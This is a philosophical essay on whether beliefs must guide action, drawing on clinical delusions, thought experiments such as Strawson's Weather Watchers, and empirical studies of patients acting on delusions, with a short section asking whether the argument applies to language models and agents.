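# Whether belief must guide action: delusions and the attribution of beliefs to artificial systems

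## Delusions, belief and the argument from action

A delusion is a clinical symptom in which a person firmly maintains a strange or unsupported claim despite strong evidence against it. Psychiatrists ordinarily describe delusions as beliefs. Many philosophers doubt this description, partly because some people report a delusion with apparent conviction and then fail to act on it. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, give two classic examples. A man in hospital claims that the nurses want to poison him, but eats the food they give him. A woman claims to be the queen, but does not behave like royalty. Bortolotti and Miyazono ask whether the man is serious and whether the woman genuinely believes what she says.

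Clinicians have long noticed that patients may not act on their delusions. Porcher's *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping* quotes the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who wrote in 1911 that patients who believed they were kings, emperors or popes spent their days mostly on mundane work, and that none who believed they were generals had ever tried to act according to that rank. Bleuler called this double bookkeeping, meaning that the patient holds the delusion alongside an ordinary understanding of the shared world.

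Whether the man believes that the nurses are poisoning him depends partly on facts about him and partly on what it takes to believe something. His eating the food counts heavily against his believing it poisoned if beliefs must guide action, but may count for little if they need not. The question of whether beliefs must guide action now also arises for artificial systems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce enormous numbers of confident statements and in many settings produce nothing else.

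### What counts as a delusion

The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5, 2013) defines a delusion as a false belief, based on mistaken inference about the outside world, that a person holds firmly even though almost everyone else disagrees and there is obvious proof to the contrary. The definition excludes beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith, and it includes value judgements only when they are too extreme to be credible. Elsewhere, the manual defines delusions more loosely as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence, without requiring them to be false.

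Almost every part of the glossary definition has been criticised. A delusion need not be false, since a man may have a delusion that his wife is unfaithful and happen to be right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some delusions cannot be falsified in practice, so it is unclear what would count as incontrovertible evidence against them, and that the exemption for shared beliefs rules out group delusions from the start. For the present question, the problem is the word "belief". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart, who asks whether delusions might be imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs. If delusions were beliefs by definition, Coltheart's question would make no sense, and the man who eats the hospital food would believe that it is poisoned whatever he did with it. But the manual exists to help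 clinicians recognise patients, and it would be odd if it also settled what a belief is. It seems better to start from the claim that the person maintains and then ask what state of mind lies behind it.

Three kinds of delusion recur in the literature:

- In the Capgras delusion, the person maintains that an impostor has taken the place of a spouse or relative.
- In the Cotard delusion, the person maintains that he or she is dead or has no body.
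- In persecutory delusions, the person maintains that other people are hostile and intend harm.

Delusions also differ in how much of a person's life they affect. A man with the Capgras delusion may show no worry about his missing wife and never look for her. Philosophers call a delusion like his circumscribed. A woman with the same delusion may come to suspect that her husband's supposed impersonator has evil plans for her, in which case her delusion is called elaborated. The puzzle about action is sharpest for circumscribed delusions.

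### Belief, desire and what people do

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in ordinary talk, where the word often suggests faith or hesitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it refers to the attitude we have, roughly, whenever we take something to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. Other attitudes can have the same object, so one person can hope that it will rain while another doubts it and a third believes it.

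Everyday psychology appeals to beliefs because, together with desires, they help explain what people do. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Her walk makes sense only if she has both the belief and the desire. They also give the general formula, which goes back to the functionalist philosophers of the mid-twentieth century: if someone desires that P and believes that doing Q will bring P about, then, all else equal, they will do Q.

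If the man in hospital believes that his food contains poison and, like nearly everyone, wants not to swallow poison, then all else equal he will not eat it. But he does eat it. So either he does not believe what he says, or he lacks the ordinary desire, or all else is not equal, perhaps because he is too listless to refuse a tray. Much of the dispute about delusions is about choosing between explanations of these kinds. The case of the woman who says she is the queen is weaker evidence, because it is far from clear what someone who really believed she was a queen would do on a psychiatric ward. She might give orders, or she might wait politely for the mistake to be discovered.

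Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief, and four accounts are relevant here. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to act, think and, on some versions, feel in characteristic ways. Representationalists hold that it is having an internal representation that plays the role of a belief in reasoning and planning. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of and predict its behaviour. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects, including its relations to perception, behaviour and other mental states. These accounts overlap, and a philosopher can be both a functionalist and a representationalist.

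In *Delusion and Doxasticism*, Noordhof argues that representationalism does not avoid the question of action. We might hope to settle whether a patient believes a claim by checking whether the patient's "belief box" contains a representation of it. But the belief box is a metaphor for representations that play a certain role in relation to behaviour and to other mental states, so anyone who looks for it must first know what that role is.

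The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several effects that functionalists often attribute to belief, two of which matter here. Someone who believes that an act will lead to something they want will typically form the intention to do it, unless a stronger desire conflicts. And someone who believes a claim will typically assert it when conditions favour sincerity. In ordinary life the two effects occur together so regularly that we seldom have to ask which counts for more. That question arises with the man who accuses the nurses and then eats his dinner, because he makes the assertion but does not act accordingly.

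### The argument from action guidance

Bortolotti and Miyazono set out the case against counting delusions as beliefs in three lines:

1. Guiding action is a constitutive feature of beliefs.
2. Delusions do not guide action.
3. So delusions are not beliefs.

They do not accept the argument, but they give it in its usual form, which is valid, so anyone who grants both premises has to grant the conclusion. The word "constitutive" makes the first premise strong. It means that a state would not be a belief at all if it did not guide action, much as a four-sided figure is not a triangle.

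There are decent reasons to accept something like this premise. Action seems to separate belief from imagination. You may well run if you believe there is an untamed lion in the room, but you will probably stay where you are if you only imagine one. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, also point out that the standard versions of functionalism, representationalism and dispositionalism all imply that a state is a belief only if it plays the causal roles distinctive of belief. Philosophers commonly count guiding action among those roles. A philosopher who rejects the premise must therefore revise either these theories or the common view of which roles are distinctive of belief.

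The premise about delusions has a different weakness. It leaves unclear how many delusions it covers. It is false if it covers all of them, since people have moved city, changed jobs and stopped speaking to their families because of delusions. A claim about some or many delusions is much more plausible, but it supports a conclusion only about those delusions. Miyazono and Bortolotti limit a broader version of the argument in this way: many delusions fail to play the roles of belief (they resist evidence, clash with the person's other beliefs, do not guide action or do not bring the expected feelings), so many delusions are not beliefs.

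The two main positions on whether delusions are beliefs each have a strong and a weak version. Doxasticism is the view that delusions are beliefs. Strong doxasticists hold that all delusions are beliefs, and weak doxasticists that some are. Anti-doxasticism is the view that delusions are states of some other sort, such as imaginings, acceptances (claims that one takes as true for a purpose) or something in between. Strong anti-doxasticists hold this about all delusions, and weak anti-doxasticists about some. The two strong views cannot both be true, but the two weak views can. For example, one can hold that the man who eats the hospital food does not believe his own accusation, and that another man, who flees to a different city to escape his persecutors, does believe in them. Much of the apparent disagreement about delusions may be between weak views that are compatible.

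Some philosophers accept that delusions can fail to guide action but still count them as beliefs, so they have to reject or soften the premise that guiding action is constitutive of belief. *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)* (2025), for example, calls delusions beliefs in its title but lists among their common features that they need not lead to action in keeping with their content.

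A companion argument appeals to evidence instead of action. It holds that beliefs are by nature responsive to evidence and delusions are not, so delusions are not beliefs. Bortolotti and Miyazono cite a woman with erotomania, the delusion that another person, usually a stranger, is in love with one. She kept her conviction even after the man told her by telephone that he did not love her and hardly remembered her. Their main reply to the argument is that ordinary beliefs resist evidence too, including prejudices, superstitions, a scientist's commitment to a favourite theory, and most people's opinions of their own talents. Anyone who relies on the argument must either find something else that disqualifies delusions or deny that these other attitudes are beliefs, as a few philosophers do for religion and superstition. Some delusions also give way eventually. Noordhof mentions LU, a patient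 who maintained that she was dead but slowly gave up the idea after somebody pointed out that she moved and talked, unlike the dead people she had come across. In the companion chapter *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, Noordhof finds every existing anti-doxastic theory unsuccessful but grants that the failure to respond rationally to evidence remains a significant basis for denying that delusions are beliefs. If that failure cannot settle the matter alone, the case for denying it depends more on the argument from action.

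### Language models and agents

Action is also where the case for machine belief looks weakest. A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a vast quantity of writing by having it estimate the next word, or fragment of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the estimates. To produce an answer, the program repeatedly selects a likely next fragment and adds it to the text so far. Further training makes the result read like a helpful assistant's reply.

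A text-only model just produces text for a reader. An agent combines a language model with software that executes some of the model's output, such as commands to open a web page, send an email or run code. The software returns the result of each command to the model as more text, and the model generates the next step.

Both kinds of system assert things, at least in the thin sense that they output declarative sentences in answer to questions. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if humans produced similar sentences, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed that their words did so, and asks whether the same is true of the models. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini, in much of the classic literature thermostats and chess computers counted as having beliefs only on a sufficiently dispositionalist view, or only in a borrowed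 sense. They think language models challenge this position, because systems with complex enough internal representations might count as believers on a wider range of theories.

With little alteration, the argument from action guidance counts against attributing beliefs to text-only models. If beliefs guide action and nothing in a text-only model does, then such a model has no beliefs. The lack of action also creates a practical problem. When a person says contradictory things, we can often find out what they think by watching what they do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a language model is easy to catch in a contradiction, but that if the model takes no actions, it is not obvious what evidence should decide which statement represents its true belief. Some researchers work with the outputs alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin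 and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs, test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts, and conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models.

The parallel between the hospital patient and a text-only model is imperfect. The patient could have refused the food, so his eating it is evidence about his state of mind. A text-only model that outputs a warning about poisoned food has no food to refuse, so its inaction is not the same kind of evidence. An agent is a closer parallel, because it can state that an online shop is a fraud and then, a few steps later, place an order there. Anyone who infers from the eaten dinner that the man does not believe what he says about the nurses should either draw the same conclusion about the agent and the shop or explain how the cases differ.

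## What it means for a belief to guide action

Philosophers connected belief with action long before anyone used the connection to argue about delusions. In *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), Alexander Bain argued that belief has no meaning except in reference to what we do. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey compared beliefs to maps by which we steer, and proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the bets a person would take on it. Richard Braithwaite wrote in the early 1930s that to believe a claim is to entertain it and be disposed to act as if it were true.

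How a person acts as if a claim were true depends on what else the person wants and believes. Someone who thinks his food is poisoned acts as if this were true by leaving it if he wants to live, or by eating it if he wants to die.

### The motivational role

The part that a state plays, together with desires, in producing action is its motivational role. For belief, the formula is the one that explained Sydney's walk to the fridge:

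> If I want p, and believe that doing q will bring about p, then, other things equal, I do q.

Noordhof spells out some of the many conditions that "other things equal" covers: I want p more than anything else, no other option presents itself, and I am able to do q. On the standard account, which Van Leeuwen gives in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, beliefs and desires jointly cause and make sense of actions that will satisfy the desires if the beliefs are true.

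The belief in the formula is about means and ends. "The nurses have poisoned my food" is not a belief of that kind, and it affects what the man does only through further beliefs, such as that eating the food will kill him. Someone who never draws that conclusion can believe the food is poisoned and still eat it. Early attempts to define beliefs purely by behaviour failed for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off water. Any list of what people who believe it will rain will do therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, which the behaviourists hoped to avoid.

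Noordhof includes more in the motivational role than the formula does. People who come to believe that p is already true stop trying to bring it about and may stop wanting it, whereas imagining p can strengthen the desire for it. Beliefs also produce emotions, which show in people's bodies and behavior. A man who believes his food is poisoned but eats it with shaking hands shows part of the role, though not the most important part.

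Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, says the idea that a belief plays a causal role when a person acts on it is ill-founded. Someone who agrees can still connect belief to action by holding that what people do makes sense in light of what they believe. The puzzle about the eaten dinner would remain on that view.

### Five strengths of the requirement

The premise that guiding action is constitutive of belief could mean at least five things, and they admit different states as beliefs.

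1. Every belief shows in action. Sydney's belief that there is a beer in the fridge passes once she walks over to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice. That belief fails if the homebody never does anything about it.

2. Every belief is a disposition to act, which something may block. The homebody now passes, since a trip to Nice would bring the belief into play, and so does a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong and keeps quiet. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, describes a state that would fail: passionate confidence in a claim, with no inclination to assert it or act on it and nothing to explain the lack.

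3. Beliefs as a kind typically guide action. Even that idle confidence may pass here, provided that it belongs to a kind of state that guides action in most people most of the time. Imagining a tiger in the room fails, because imaginings of that sort usually leave a person's conduct as it was.

4. Beliefs have the function of guiding action. A heart has the function of pumping even when it fails to pump, and a belief might likewise have a function that it never performs. Kengo Miyazono defends delusions as beliefs along these lines. If functions come from evolutionary history, the states of a being that came together by chance this morning fail, however normally it behaves.

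5. Belief requires no link to action. Mandelbaum and Ballarini define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, a definition that leaves action out, although they give belief its usual place in explaining what people do. A creature that could never act might pass. A child's thought that she has a trunk fails even while it moves her arm, because she does not regard it as true.

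What a kind of state typically does can differ from its function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, for example, though that is their function. Philosophers also disagree about whether belonging to the right kind is enough to make a state a belief. Noordhof quotes an earlier article in which Schwitzgebel insists that a state must play the role of belief in the person who has it, whatever it does in the rest of the population.

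The argument from action guidance works only if "guide action" means the same thing in both premises. If every belief must show in action, the man who eats his dinner does not believe his delusion, but then the homebody who never acts on his belief about Nice has no such belief either. If a belief is a disposition that something may block, the critic has to show that the man lacks the disposition, and one dinner is not enough to show that. If the requirement applies to beliefs as a kind, the critic has to show that delusions are a separate kind and that this kind usually does not affect conduct. If it concerns functions, the critic needs to know what the mechanism behind the delusion is for, which nobody can tell from a patient's behaviour. Weakening the premise makes it easier to accept, but the critic then needs to know much more about delusions than that some patients fail to act on them.

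### Creatures that cannot act

Not every belief leads to action, as paralysis shows. A woman who wakes up paralysed after an accident can believe that there is a glass of water by the bed, and want it, but not reach for it. Her case is still compatible with the view that beliefs are dispositions. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that paralysed people remain agents, and that they are frustrated partly because they have dispositions that do not lead to actions.

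The philosopher Galen Strawson describes a harder case in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, that take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, and they conceive of a world in space around them. But they lack the physiology for any sort of behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. A Weather Watcher can believe that rain is coming and hope that it holds off without any observer being able to tell.

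A dispositionalist might answer that the creature does have a disposition, since it would take shelter if it had legs. Strawson rejects this answer, and Milligan agrees, on the grounds that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Without a rule like this, almost anything would count as having almost any disposition. Milligan imagines being disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body does not have this disposition, even though it would applaud if somebody first organised it into Milligan.

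The rule plainly holds for heaps of chemicals, but less clearly for the Weather Watchers, which already think and want things. Giving a Weather Watcher legs might turn it into an agent, or just give an existing agent something to act with. Which is right depends on whether thinking is itself something an agent does, a question that also matters for patients.

A more basic worry is that Strawson simply stipulates that the creatures have beliefs. Something has to make it true that a Weather Watcher believes rain is coming rather than just picturing it. Its inner life might be enough, since it could feel surprised when the sky clears or infer that the ground will soon be wet. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes a belief as a cluster of dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences, and to enter further mental states, for instance by drawing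 conclusions. No single disposition is necessary. On that account a Weather Watcher could fit the pattern for believing that rain is coming rather well, and Schwitzgebel's later article mentions Strawson's creatures as a case in which attributing beliefs probably seems natural.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, notes that Strawson's main target was the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, and takes the thought experiment further. We can imagine Weather Watchers that have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. According to Roughley, they cannot lose the capacity to believe, because nothing can want the sky to clear without some conception of how things are. This makes belief more basic than wanting, but it relies on the disputed assumption that belief survives the loss of action.

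The Weather Watchers are a problem for the view that belief requires a disposition to outward behaviour. But they give little support to the claim that the man in hospital believes what he says, because he can push the tray away. If he does believe it, something other than an inability to act has to explain why he eats.

### What counts as an excuse

An excusing condition is a circumstance that explains why someone does not act on a belief they have. Schwitzgebel's example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Someone with this belief would ordinarily offer a beer to a thirsty guest. Joe might not, because he is stingy, or because he has blacked out, or because the sound of his voice would set off a bomb, and none of this counts against his having the belief. But suppose a guest asks for beer and Joe replies that he has none. If he understood the question, is not lying, and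 nothing outside him is interfering, we would naturally conclude that he does not realise the beer is there. The case is less clear if Joe knows that the fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think that Budweiser is a kind of beer.

Schwitzgebel considers sorting good excuses from bad ones by how wide a range of circumstances the failure affects. Joe acts like a believer again once the gunman leaves or the guest goes home, so his failure affects only a narrow range. But Schwitzgebel doubts that this principle adds anything. We say that rivers erode the outer bank at a bend, other things equal, and we excuse frozen rivers because they do not threaten the generalisation. Calling an exception harmless because it leaves the generalisation standing just repeats what "other things equal" meant. We still have to judge how widely the person will depart from the pattern and how much those departures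 matter.

Noordhof distinguishes two cases. In one, a person has a state with the full role of belief, but circumstances keep that role from showing. In the other, the state has only part of the role even in ordinary circumstances. This strengthens the appeal to excuses, because a state of the first kind would still be a belief even if circumstances always kept it from playing its role. That is coherent, as lifelong paralysis shows. But it also makes delusions rather easy to defend as beliefs, since with enough excuses any assertion could express a belief.

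When an excuse is offered for someone's not acting on a belief, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence for the excuse besides the inaction itself, and for some idea of when the person would act. Joe's stinginess could pass this test if he also hides the biscuits, and drinks the beer once the guest has gone. We could test the excuses for the man in hospital the same way. If he eats because he is too listless to refuse, he should also neglect other things he wants. If he eats because he is desperately hungry, he should choose a sealed packet over an open plate when the nurses offer him both. If he does neither, the excuse looks like a guess made to protect the claim that he has the belief.

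People sometimes fail to act because of a lapse in memory. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, discuss a driver who receives an email saying that a bridge will be out, takes the route to it anyway, and remembers the email only on the approach. Schwitzgebel treats this as an in-between belief, a case where neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is right. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the driver stored the belief but failed to retrieve it. They think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so a belief that guides what someone says may not influence what they do. This gives representationalists a way to explain why people assert one thing and act on another. Like any other excuse for a failure to act, the explanation needs to be checked, and the driver's belated recollection provides some evidence for it.

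### Five pounds to pull the trigger

High stakes can also keep a belief from guiding action. Noordhof discusses a familiar example in which someone believes that a gun is unloaded and is offered £5 to point it at her own head and pull the trigger. She may well refuse, and her refusal is compatible with her belief, because even a small chance that she is wrong could outweigh a gain of £5.

If her confidence that the gun is unloaded is c, and she counts her death as a loss of £2 million (an illustrative figure), pulling the trigger for £5 is worth it only if c × £5 is greater than (1 − c) × £2 million.

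| Confidence that the gun is unloaded | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | £4.95 | £20,000 | Refuse |
| 99.9% | just under £5 | £2,000 | Refuse |
| 99.999% | just under £5 | £20 | Refuse |
| 99.9999% | just under £5 | £2 | Accept |

The break-even point is a chance of about one in 400,000 that the gun is loaded, and few people are that sure a gun is unloaded. Yet if she is 99.9 per cent confident that it is unloaded, she would gladly bet £5 on it at even odds, with an expected profit of £4.99. The same confidence therefore guides her action when she bets but not in the first situation.

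Noordhof mentions two descriptions of this and does not choose between them. On the first, she never really believed that the gun was unloaded, because a real belief would give way only to evidence. On the second, she believed it throughout, and high stakes are an excusing condition. The second seems better. If refusing the bet showed that she had no belief, by the same standard hardly anyone would believe that their parked car is still where they left it, since hardly anyone would stake their life on it for £5.

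This excuse does not extend to the man in hospital, because he risks more by ignoring the belief than by acting on it. Suppose that missing dinner would be as bad for him as losing £20, and eating poison as bad as losing £2 million. He should then refuse the tray if he thinks the chance of poison is greater than one in 100,000. Even a slight suspicion of the nurses would give him reason to go hungry. His eating is therefore much stronger evidence against belief than her refusal to pull the trigger, and any excuse for it would have to be something like listlessness or hunger.

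### Imaginings that move people

Even if beliefs must guide action, other states might guide it too. David Velleman argued in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000) that imagination does. Children pretending to be elephants imagine that they have drawn water into their trunks from a pail, and that blowing will spray another child. They want to spray the other child, so they blow, as they would if they believed that their trunks were full of water. In an adult case that Velleman adapted from David Hume, a person hanging at a great height in a metal cage knows that the cage will hold, but imagines falling and clings to the bars.

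Velleman concluded that imagining and believing dispose people to behave in the same way, and that they differ because the mind regulates beliefs, but not imaginings, in ways designed to make them reflect the truth. *Aiming at Truth* describes a view that grew out of such arguments, on which the motivational role is necessary but not sufficient for belief, since assumption, imagination and alief (an automatic reaction that can run against what a person believes) also have it. The dispute continues, and *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) contrasts the view that imaginings can motivate as beliefs do with the view that belief's role in motivation is unique.

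If Velleman is right, the fact that a patient acts on a delusion does not prove that the delusion is a belief, because the patient might be acting on something imagined.

One reply is that imaginings never cause action directly. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich have proposed that the child acts on a belief about what would happen if she were an elephant, together with a desire to behave in a similar way. Van Leeuwen objects with an example of pretending to shoot a professor over a bad grade, using a pen as the gun. Nichols and Stich's account requires the player to believe that he would, or at least might, shoot a professor who gave him a bad grade, and Van Leeuwen has never believed this. But the game may include pretending to be a violent person, and the player can easily believe that a violent person might shoot, which weakens the objection.

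Van Leeuwen's stronger point is that Velleman's examples come from settings that suit imagination. Suppose Josh's uncle dies and leaves him one of two houses, one on the beach and one with rats, and a letter gives him the address. If the address is that of the beach house, Josh looks for deals on grills and surfboards while idly imagining life in the house with rats. If it is that of the house with rats, he looks for an exterminator and imagines the beach. He believes in one scenario what he imagines in the other, and his behaviour follows his beliefs in both. Imaginings sometimes fit the bare formula for the motivational role, but their effects over the whole range of what people do are very different from those of beliefs.

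Noordhof draws on this difference to propose that belief is the most context-insensitive of the states that have the motivational role, meaning the one that plays it across the most contexts. Children's imaginings stop motivating them outside the game, while their beliefs continue to. Many beliefs also keep guiding them inside the game. Children who pretend that a lump of playdough is a pie act surprised if somebody really tries to eat it. *On the relation between pretense and belief* uses the word "quarantining" for the way children keep pretend events inside the pretence, so that a child who spills pretend tea does not expect a wet table. One could try to give imagining the same role and list exceptions for the contexts where it fails to motivate people, but that list would be much longer than the one for belief.

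This works well for the elephants. It is less helpful when a person's states favour different actions, because "most context-insensitive" is a comparison. The man in hospital may act on his thought about poison more often than on any daydream, but act on his trust in the food at every meal. It is not obvious whether the thought about poison has to be more context-insensitive than the daydreams or than the trust in the food to count as a belief.

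### Default background and practical setting

Noordhof's definition draws partly on Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on planning and intention. Bratman noticed that people often take a claim for granted in one context without believing it. A builder drawing up a yearly budget may assume there will be no good deals on materials, while suspecting that there will be. The builder makes no such assumption in casual conversation. Bratman calls this acceptance in a context. Beliefs, by contrast, form the "default cognitive background" of a person's deliberation, which the person can adjust in particular contexts.

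Van Leeuwen requires more of beliefs. They must be available to motivate action in all practical settings, while imaginings and acceptances motivate action only in certain settings. People also rely on their beliefs to recognize which setting they are in and to choose to act on the other attitudes there. Van Leeuwen illustrates this with a childhood game in which he and a friend, Chris, were heroes fighting monsters in a magical kingdom. Chris called out that he was stuck in the mud, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic. When Chris said that he was really stuck, Van Leeuwen stopped playing and went to pull Chris's boot out, which he could not have been led to do by imagining.

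There is also a regress argument. Suppose that acting on an imagining requires representing the setting as a game. If that representation guided action only in certain settings, the person would need another representation to recognise those settings, and so on without end. This is a good argument that some states guide action in every setting, but it does not show that all beliefs do. Critics who deny that delusions are beliefs need the claim about all beliefs.

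Noordhof objects to the stronger demand, which Van Leeuwen also uses in a 2014 article on religious belief. In Noordhof's example, a man believes that Isabel is untrustworthy and will betray any secret, but he confides in her in the charm of the moment. He still believes that she is untrustworthy but is not attending to it. For Bratman, a belief can belong to the default background even if it fails to operate in a context because the person is distracted or has set it aside. Noordhof thinks that if a belief had to operate in every setting to which it was relevant, we might have to conclude that there are no beliefs. If "available" means only that a belief could come into play in any setting, the example is no problem for Van Leeuwen, and his view is close to Bratman's.

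The difference matters for a man whose delusion surfaces only when doctors ask about it. If beliefs must operate in every relevant setting, his delusion is not a belief. On Bratman's view, we have to find out what he takes for granted when he plans his day. It counts against belief if the poison never enters his planning, but not if he keeps it in mind and sets it aside at dinner, as someone might set aside a worry about a plane in order to board it.

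Van Leeuwen limits the account to mentally healthy people and suspects that it becomes much harder with mental illness. One of his cases is almost the reverse of the man in hospital. A woman with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder felt she had to say prayers in sequences of five to protect her family from car accidents and other disasters. She said she knew the disasters would not happen, but she felt compelled to act on the thoughts. If action determined what people believe, she would believe in the prayers. Van Leeuwen thinks her thoughts had taken on more of the roles of belief than other attitudes usually do, but not all of them.

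### Speech and thought

The actions in these examples are mostly bodily ones, such as fetching beer, refusing food and firing a gun. But the man in hospital has at least accused the nurses over the poison, and people speak on purpose, so the motivational formula fits speech too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and days later tells a ten-year-old daughter so while they watch a video about molluscs. People can do little with a belief like this except talk about it. If speech did not count as action, much of what educated people believe would hardly ever guide their actions.

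It is sensible to count speech as action and then ask, as with any other action, in how many contexts the state produces it. If speech counted in full, without this further question, every delusion that a patient reports would already have guided an action, and the argument from action guidance would fail at once. That seems too quick, because the children in Velleman's example may also announce that they are elephants, and nobody would treat the announcement as proof of belief. A patient who makes a delusional accusation only in interviews gives weak evidence of belief, while one who keeps repeating it to family and police, even as he loses his friends over it, gives much better evidence. Noordhof makes a similar point about how much people can lose by such avowals. For Schwitzgebel, a text-only model could never believe anything if belief required bodily action, but it might if dispositions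 to produce language were enough.

Whether inner reasoning counts as action is more contentious. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli 2017) examines a later argument by Strawson that few mental events are actions. On this view, a person can set herself to think about a problem, but she does not intentionally control which judgement or idea results, so the result is not something she does. Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke, count judging and deciding as actions. If they are right, a Weather Watcher acts when it works out from the clouds whether it will rain, and its beliefs guide that action. The story then no longer shows that there can be belief without action.

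We can avoid most of this difficulty by reserving "action" for outward conduct, including speech, and treating reasoning as a separate sign of belief, as Schwitzgebel does. A patient who lies awake working out why the nurses want him dead, but eats his breakfast in the morning, then shows one sign of belief (reasoning) and lacks another (action). The definition also affects clinical figures on how often people act on their delusions, because researchers must first decide whether complaining to the head nurse, for example, counts as acting on a delusion.

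## How often people act on their delusions

For most of the twentieth century, psychiatrists assumed that patients rarely act on their delusions. Bleuler wrote in his 1924 textbook that patients who claim to be dogs seldom bark, and that people who feel persecuted sometimes complain or defend themselves but much more often do nothing to attain their goal. Later textbooks repeated the claim or ignored the subject. If the claim were right, the second premise of the argument from action guidance, that delusions do not guide action, would be nearly true. In *Acting on delusions. I*, Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) looked for data supporting the claim, found hardly any, and collected their own.

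### Asking patients and their relatives

Over seven months, the researchers checked all acute admissions to two London hospitals, and later a third, for adults with psychosis and at least one delusion that did not simply match their mood. Of the 98 patients who qualified, 83 agreed to an interview and were well enough for one. Each patient chose the delusion that mattered most, and the interviewer went through a list of things it might have led the patient to do or stop doing in the past month.

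Sixty per cent reported at least one such action (the paper's abstract gives "half"), and 20 per cent reported three or more. About a third had tried to stop whatever they thought was happening, a quarter had tried to protect themselves, and 18 per cent had hit someone. Some had given things up. Thirty-six per cent had stopped meeting friends, and 19 per cent said the delusion had stopped them eating or drinking something, unlike the man who eats the food he calls poisoned.

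The interviewers did not check whether the patients had done these things. But for 59 of the patients, the researchers interviewed someone who knew them, usually a close relative. These informants described what the patient had been doing, and four clinicians judged whether the behaviour fitted the patient's delusions. They found a probable or definite fit with the main delusion in 28 cases and with at least one delusion in 45.

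The two methods gave broadly similar totals but did not identify the same people. One woman of 22 believed that people were trying to harm her with occult powers. She denied having done anything about it, but her parents said she had assaulted them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and complained to the police about their diabolic powers. Another woman, aged 30, thought that impostors had replaced people in her neighbourhood. She said she had asked them who they really were and had looked for somewhere else to live, but her sister had noticed neither. Wessely and colleagues suspect that the methods measure different things, since patients decide which of their actions were due to a delusion, while clinicians judge from outside which actions seem to fit it. The figure of 60 per cent is therefore rough, but for the old consensus to be right, nearly all the patients' reports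 and nearly all the clinicians' judgements would have to be mistaken.

Two later studies of patients with schizophrenia in India used the same interview schedule and got similar results. Patel (2019), in *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia*, found that 51 of 77 patients had acted on their delusions. Verma (2023), in *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia*, found that 34 of 56 had. Ten of the 22 patients Verma classed as not acting had talked to someone about the delusion, so talking evidently did not count as acting. Informants also said that eight of the 22 had felt unsafe at home and taken extra precautions, such as locking the door. Verma's rate may therefore be too low.

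In *Acting on Delusions. II*, a companion to the London paper, Buchanan, Reed and colleagues compared patients who acted on their delusions with those who did not. Among 79 inpatients, those who said they had acted were more likely to know of evidence for the delusion and to have looked for it. They also tended to become less sure when someone challenged them, and to feel sad, frightened or anxious because of the delusion. We also expect beliefs to be connected to evidence and emotion in these ways. If these features tend to occur together, some delusions resemble beliefs in several ways and others in hardly any, as someone who holds both weak views would predict. But the pattern disappeared when informants, rather than patients, described the behaviour. Patients who like to give a coherent account of themselves may simply report both more evidence and more action.

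### Protecting oneself from persecutors

In the London study, the clinicians judged that patients acted on persecutory delusions more often than on other kinds. Much of the later research concerns safety behaviours, which are things people do to prevent the harm they expect. These include staying indoors, scanning the street and being friendly to a suspected enemy. Such behaviour is easy to miss. One of Wessely and colleagues' patients wore a green tie because he believed that the IRA was watching him and that the tie would protect him.

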